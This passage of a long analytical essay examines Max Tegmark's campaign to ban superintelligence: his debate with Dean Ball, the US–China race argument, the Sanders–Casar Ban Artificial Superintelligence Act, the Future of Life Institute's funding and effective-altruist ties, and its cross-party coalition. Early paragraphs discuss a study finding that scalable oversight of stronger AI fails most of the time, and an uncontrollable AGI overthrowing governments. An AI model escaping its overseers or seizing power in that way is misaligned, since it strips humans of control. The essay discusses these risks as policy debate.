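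Whichever figure is right, reactor engineers can calculate it from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has such data for an AI's obedience. Tegmark and three MIT students tried to calculate the odds that control would fail under one popular proposal, called recursive scalable oversight, in which less capable systems help people supervise more capable ones. In their most optimistic scenario, it failed 92% of the time. A panel that accepted this result would reject every superintelligence that relied on the method, so the approval scheme would act as a ban until somebody found a better method. Tegmark would be content with that, but a company that wanted to comply would still not know what evidence would be enough.

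Ball was at least as worried about politics. Once an agency can block a general-purpose technology, he argued, industries and professions that stand to lose from it will try to use that power. He said he would worry little if the Supreme Court voted on each new model based solely on whether it was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to vote for release. But a panel that included union representatives and had to consider jobs might block a useful product. Tegmark agreed that people had signed the statement for many different reasons, and said he would happily start by requiring only a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government. He offered no way to prevent such a narrow law from being expanded.

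Ball preferred to leave general-purpose models alone and regulate the places where they could do damage. He said America regulates the restaurant that serves the sandwich, not the computers that helped get the ham there. For biological weapons, this would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lawsuits could deal with most other harms. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits do not work when the damage far exceeds the company's assets, and that such risks are a classic reason for rules made in advance. Much of his case then rested on his very low estimate of the danger and his suspicion that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that thalidomide's makers would not have released their drug either if they had known the harm it would do.

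The largest gap in Tegmark's scheme concerns timing. In the debate he mostly described approval before launch, but the Hugging Face attack happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule about launches would not have prevented it. He had anticipated the problem in *The Hopium Wars*, where he wrote that rules for work that could cause a pandemic cover development as well as deployment, and that potentially uncontrollable AGI belongs in the same category. A regulator would then have to decide which projects need permission before anyone can test what they do. That means drawing the line Tegmark hoped to avoid, most likely as a limit on computation.

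Ball said in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the actual statement. He was right. The two men were closer on licensing than on the ban, and Ball said he would have been open, depending on the details, to a statement that asked AI labs for guarantees based on tests of their models.

### China and the "suicide race"

In 2023 FLI's staff could say that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but a prohibition with no end date gives those countries as long as they need. Ball thought it would be very damaging for America to slow down while others did not. Tegmark says China is the main reason people in Washington give for not regulating AI.

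Tegmark answered this argument in *The Hopium Wars*, which criticized the "entente" strategy of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Under that strategy, democracies build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and use their lead to win over other countries. Tegmark objected that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas in a "suicide race" both sides lose massively if either one wins. He put AGI in the second category because, he argued, companies are closer to building it than to controlling it, and an American AGI that nobody could control would overthrow the American government as surely as a Chinese one would.

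He argued that each country should therefore restrain its own companies for selfish reasons, just as it regulates its own medicines. Both countries could still compete freely over "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals. Once both had national standards, they would have reason to harmonise them and strong-arm other countries into following.

Tegmark told Ball a story he had heard from Elon Musk as evidence that Beijing might see things this way. In spring 2023 Musk warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country in place of the Communist Party. There were "a lot of long faces", and within a month, Tegmark said, China had rolled out its first AI regulations. The story is second-hand, and those regulations were not China's first, since it already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.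 Tegmark's broader point, that the party likes control and would not knowingly let a company build something that could overthrow it, is more convincing.

That argument depends heavily on the words "knowingly" and "could", however. Tegmark noted in the essay that Amodei and other supporters of the entente accept that AI smarter than people could take over, but predict that they will keep control. To anyone who believes that, the race to superintelligence is still an arms race. President Trump seems to be one of them. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him in September 2026 as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

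Even a president who shares Tegmark's pessimism might have a reason to race. If his 92% is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and China will build it whatever America does, then standing aside leaves a 92% chance of catastrophe and an 8% chance that China comes out in charge. If America builds it first, the chance of catastrophe is the same but the 8% goes to America, so a cynical president would still race. Standing aside might improve the odds for everyone, though, if racing makes both sides careless, as Tegmark thinks it does. The case for stopping is much stronger if China would stop when America stopped, since that could remove the danger altogether. Tegmark's pessimism is therefore a strong reason for the two governments to stop together, but a weaker reason for either to stop alone.

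For the United States and China to stop together, each would need a way to know that the other had stopped. Tegmark told Ball he was confident that China watches its AI companies much more closely than America watches its own. He may well be right, but Beijing's oversight of its companies does not help Washington check on Beijing. A licensing agency for companies might also miss a secret military project, even in its own country. In *The Hopium Wars* Tegmark expected international coordination to follow once the main countries had national standards, but he did not explain there or in the debate how one government would catch another cheating.

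Sanders likes to compare the task to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Inspectors could count missiles, but a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Ball similarly said that "bits" are very hard to regulate. Chips and data centres are easier to find, so FLI's 2023 idea of tracking large pools of computing power still looks like the best place to start. Like any computation limit, though, it becomes less effective as training gets cheaper, because a secret project can then fit into a smaller building.

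### The Sanders bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Casar complained that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck, and Tegmark similarly complains that it is less regulated than sandwiches. The bill combines a ban, a pause and a licensing system.

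The ban would be permanent, whereas FLI's statement allowed for lifting the prohibition later. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use measures such as export controls to prevent it abroad.

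Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the limit in the worked example above. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. This part of the bill resembles Tegmark's "FDA for AI" and also covers development.

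The ban defines superintelligence and prohibits it, which Tegmark told Ball a law should not do. It runs into the problem Ball predicted, because the summary's phrase "match or exceed" would cover AGI as well as superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

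In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen found a bigger problem in the bill's text. The bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would ban products that people already use. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

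Supporters could reply that they intend to stop today's most advanced systems, but that would be a much broader ban than one on superintelligence, and the poll Tegmark cited did not cover it. Some allies also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

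Sanders has also proposed, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a cruder measure that would be easier to police. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, calls for an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres. Inspectors could check for construction without having to define superintelligence. But a halt to construction would also hold back the tool AI that Tegmark wants, and companies would keep the computers they already have.

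Neither chamber appears to have held a hearing or a vote on the superintelligence bill, which Cappelletti thought was unlikely to pass when it came out. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

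Recursive self-improvement is closer to Tegmark's main fear, but a ban on it would need a careful definition. Ball pointed out in the debate that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers. Tegmark answered that humans had always been part of those loops. Whether humans are still part of the loop is a possible test, but it would be hard to apply at a company where AI does most of the research and a person signs it off. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. When an interviewer asked Casar how his ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Schlangen found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

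## Effective altruist ties and the alliance from Sanders to Bannon

Some critics distrust the links between Tegmark's institute and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Others object to the political figures who now campaign with him, from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term.

### Was the pause letter longtermist?

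Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, published a joint response. In *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter they say 'ignores the actual harms'*, Coldewey (2023) quotes their main charge, that the hypothetical risks FLI raised were "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores the harm AI already does. Longtermism is the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a leading moral priority, and many effective altruists hold it.

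The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, data theft, synthetic media that helps those already in power, and the concentration of that power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' output.

In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres went further and argued that longtermists had created the problem they now feared. Torres said they had presented AGI as a saviour that would bring humanity a magnificent future, billionaires had believed them, and companies had started building AGI.

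People can fear extinction without being longtermists, though longtermists have an extra reason to fear it. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means an expected 80 million deaths, even without counting future generations. Including those generations changes the conclusion only when the probability is tiny. At odds of one in a billion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is eight, and no government would halt an industry for that. But if 10^58 people might live in the future, a figure Bender mocked on her podcast, the expected loss at the same odds is 10^49 lives, which outweighs everything else.

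Tegmark thinks catastrophe is probable and close, so his case doesn't rest on odds like these. Critics who reject longtermism therefore still have to address his estimate.

### Board, donors and shared ideas

The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that the institute is "not affiliated with the Effective Altruist movement or longtermism" and that no donor except Jaan Tallinn has a role in its decisions.

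Tallinn co-founded Skype and FLI, and has sat on FLI's board since the beginning. According to Fortune (2020), he also co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. FLI's *Finances* page describes him as a past donor who takes part in decisions as one of five directors.

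FLI's best-documented EA grants came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* (2016) explains one and lists several others. The *Future of Life Institute* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's own website, also lists $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. VICE World News and the watchdog site InfluenceWatch report that the biggest gifts came from other sources.

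| Donor | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2015 | $10 million | VICE World News |
| Open Philanthropy | 2015 | $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 to 2020 | $626,000 in four grants | Open Philanthropy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2020 | $500,000 | EA Forum |
| Elon Musk | 2021 | $4 million | VICE World News |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | $665.8 million in cryptocurrency | InfluenceWatch |

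Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave far more than any other donor. VICE World News mentions only $25 million from him, apparently because it counted a single grants programme. The EA Forum puts Open Philanthropy's total at $1.9 million, slightly higher than the table does. Even with that higher total, the Open Philanthropy and Survival and Flourishing money together comes to less than half a percent of Buterin's gift.

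That gift still funds FLI. In 2025, FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, and did little fundraising. An EA foundation that disliked its policies would now have hardly any financial influence over it.

Tallinn matters more than the old grants because he has a vote on FLI's board. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. FLI refuses donations from AI companies, including Anthropic, and says its conflict-of-interest policy binds Tallinn like every other director. That is a reasonable safeguard, but an assurance that donors have no say is weaker when one donor is an exception.

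FLI had clear intellectual ties to effective altruism (EA) by 2016. Open Philanthropy wrote that year that if it gave nothing, FLI would probably raise the money from others with similar values, such as "donors from the effective altruism community". It also noted FLI's relationships with EA groups on university campuses. *Effective Altruism and Existential Risks* (Davey, 2016), an article on FLI's website, describes an FLI staff member touring universities to explain how effective altruism and existential risk fit together.

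Tegmark also spoke at the movement's EA Global conference, on the *Risks and Benefits of Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 and again in 2017, with a talk that had "effective altruism" in its title. He discussed the movement's priorities with the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a Future of Life Institute podcast (Future of Life Institute, 2019). He was also a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in EA (Wiblin and Harris, 2022).

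None of this makes him a member, and EA has no membership list to check. "Not affiliated" is a fair answer to whether FLI belongs to the movement. The finances page addresses whether donors control FLI, and does so fairly well except in Tallinn's case. Neither addresses the ideas FLI shares with effective altruists, where the overlap is obvious. FLI could say that it agrees with many of them about extinction, which would not make the danger any more or less real. Tegmark does not appear to have published a denial.

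### The rejected Swedish grant

FLI was embarrassed in January 2023, before the pause letter, when the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that Tegmark had signed a letter promising $100,000 to the foundation of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish website that Expo calls pro-Nazi. The site's editor-in-chief had cast doubt on the Holocaust, and another editor had urged readers to vote for the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

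When Expo asked about the money in December 2022, Tegmark replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". Expo sent him the letter with his signature, and he stopped answering.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) explains that FLI grants go through seven steps, from application to payment. This one reached the fourth, a non-binding notice of intent, in August 2022. FLI then looked more closely and rejected it in November, about a month before Expo got in touch, and never paid anything. Tegmark's brother had written for the site, but FLI said he did so unpaid and would have gained nothing from the grant. It also said that Tegmark's mother had died on the day the press first made contact, which helps explain his silence.

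His denial may have been true on a narrow reading, since a notice of intent is not a grant, but it was misleading because he had signed the notice. FLI's excuse that the site played down its extremism is not very convincing either. FLI changed its mind partly because it found that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart, and Tegmark could have read that in his native Swedish before he signed. Still, the evidence suggests careless vetting rather than sympathy. Tegmark told VICE World News that FLI would keep working with people across the political spectrum and would always oppose racism and bigotry.

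### Building the coalition

FLI's superintelligence statement of October 2025 drew support from a wide political spectrum. Its first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates. Bannon also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry.

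Tegmark then tried to turn a list of names into a movement. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a closed meeting of about 90 political, religious, labour and community leaders at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. Participants told Nguyen that Tegmark had invited them and that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. FLI deliberately left out the AI industry because Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, had noticed that companies tend to dominate any meeting they attend.

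The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI published on 4 March. Only a few of its 33 principles concern superintelligence, and one of those repeats the prohibition from the 2025 statement. The others deal mostly with nearer-term problems. They include pre-release testing of chatbots for suicide risk, labels on AI-made content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

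Hardin (2026) lists the endorsers for FLI in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, as did the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. FLI briefly overstated its support, telling Nguyen that the union federation AFL-CIO had signed when only the separate AFL-CIO Tech Institute had.

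FLI also set aside up to $8 million for advertisements in five states. On 9 March it announced that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had directed state agencies to work with FLI on writing a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

Tegmark treats the alliance's political breadth as a point in his favour. On Sanders's panel he said he had been "screaming into the void" since at least 2014, and that the past few months had brought what he jokingly calls the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". According to Dawn, he told reporters when the declaration came out that no clear alternative to the AI race had ever had such broad backing.

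The coalition is good evidence that the worry is not confined to one party or to effective altruists. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She also had a practical reason to join, since lawmakers would be more nervous if churches, other unions and some conservatives pressed them about child safety alongside her union than if it did so alone.

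The coalition is weaker evidence of how many people agree. Even the least popular principle won 94% approval in New Orleans, but FLI had chosen the attendees. FLI's poll of voters is more useful. Nguyen reports that support ranged from 69% to 80% across the parties. But most people will agree that humans should stay in charge of AI when agreeing requires nothing of them, and the poll did not measure what they would give up for it.

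### Objections from the left

Nathalie Maréchal, the technology-policy researcher who, on Bender and Hanna's podcast, criticised Sanders's panel, thinks progressives have mistaken effective altruists for allies because effective altruists are quarrelling with right-wing technology billionaires. She said the mistake is easier to make because effective altruists are funding congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks.

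The campaign money is not FLI's, since American law bars a charity of its kind from supporting candidates. Maréchal also makes a broader argument against allying with people who fear extinction. Colleagues in progressive nonprofits tell her to do so because the same policies would also reduce discrimination and poverty. She says such an alliance is impossible because the extinction risk is "made up".

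That doesn't follow, because a safety inspector with the power to block a chatbot that encourages suicide protects teenagers whether or not superintelligence arrives. The same inspector could also block a model that helps make biological weapons. The declaration also meets some of the demands from the 2023 response, such as labels for synthetic media and legal liability for developers.

But Maréchal has reason to worry about what a broad alliance leaves out. The declaration doesn't mention discrimination, policing, copyright or the low-paid workers who filter and label data. Gebru and her co-authors included the exploitation of workers in their 2023 list of harms. The progressive organisers and Trump supporters at the meeting might have found it hard to agree on a principle about racial bias, though nobody has published minutes showing whether anyone proposed one.

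Spitfire News raised a different problem after attending a town hall held by Humans First, a campaign group that began inside the Center for AI Safety. One of its organisers was Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, whom Tegmark had also invited to New Orleans. Spitfire News argued that Democrats may help pass laws against the technology companies, but the Trump administration and governors like DeSantis will enforce them. It cited a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots. To comply, companies would probably have to check everyone's age, and adults might have to upload identity documents.

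FLI's partnership with DeSantis raises the same question, although the article was not about FLI. People who report harm from a companion app may disclose very private things. State agencies would presumably receive those reports, and FLI cannot choose who governs Florida, even if it helps write the form.

Sharing a stage with Bannon is harder to defend to someone like Maréchal, who thinks the real emergency is the dismantling of American democracy. Tegmark does not appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest thing to a reply is a refrain Javorsky kept hearing in New Orleans, that people "will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they get AI right. This should convince anyone who expects machines to take over within a few years, but Maréchal believes such machines are imaginary, so in her view the alliance gives Bannon respectability and gets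 nothing in return.

### Objections from the right and from industry

Critics on the right suspect that effective altruists are using conservatives as a disguise. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces Humans First to the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, claimed somebody had packaged the group to sell regulation to conservatives. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" organisation, accused the EA movement of hiring just enough Republicans to claim bipartisan support.

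Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, denied taking any of Moskovitz's money. A month after its town hall in New York, Humans First relaunched as a purely conservative group. Kremer admitted that working with the left had failed. "In theory, it was a great idea," she said, but the two sides worked and talked in completely different ways.

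FLI's coalition has lasted longer, and the charge of disguise fits it less well. FLI puts its own name on the meetings and advertisements, and teachers' unions and church networks don't need an EA foundation to tell them that chatbots can harm children. But FLI did choose the guests and commission the poll, so the declaration did not arise spontaneously. Allen made a similar point when he told Nguyen that no amount of money, media or social engineering could manufacture a pro-human movement.

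The White House's David Sacks was blunter, calling Humans First "a censorship power play" while its New York meeting was still going on, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Dawn writes that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI itself of "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China. Having conservative allies makes that accusation harder to dismiss as a partisan quarrel, but the allies do not answer it, because they disagree with each other about what to do about China.

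### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

That disagreement became public on 15 September 2026, when FLI held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders told them that "when you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes". He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

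Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon, who spoke next, attacked the technology "oligarchs" much as Sanders had, but wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. China would get no American chips or technology. Bannon also thought Congress was too slow and wanted Trump to use executive power, whereas Sanders was about to introduce a bill.

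Tegmark's claim about shared concern holds up reasonably well despite the speakers' disagreement. Two men who agree on very little both told an audience that AI companies have too much power and that the government must restrain them. But the declaration they had gathered to promote has no principle on China, treaties or export controls, so its signatories never had to settle that disagreement.

Their positions do not directly contradict each other. During the Cold War the United States kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while signing arms treaties with it, and Sanders's bill provides for both export controls and international agreements. A chip embargo might even give China a reason to negotiate.

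The larger difference is that Tegmark wants each country to restrain its own companies first, while Bannon wants to cut China off before America turns to domestic rules. If Washington took Bannon's advice, it could spend years tightening the embargo while American companies kept building the technology Tegmark wants to stop.
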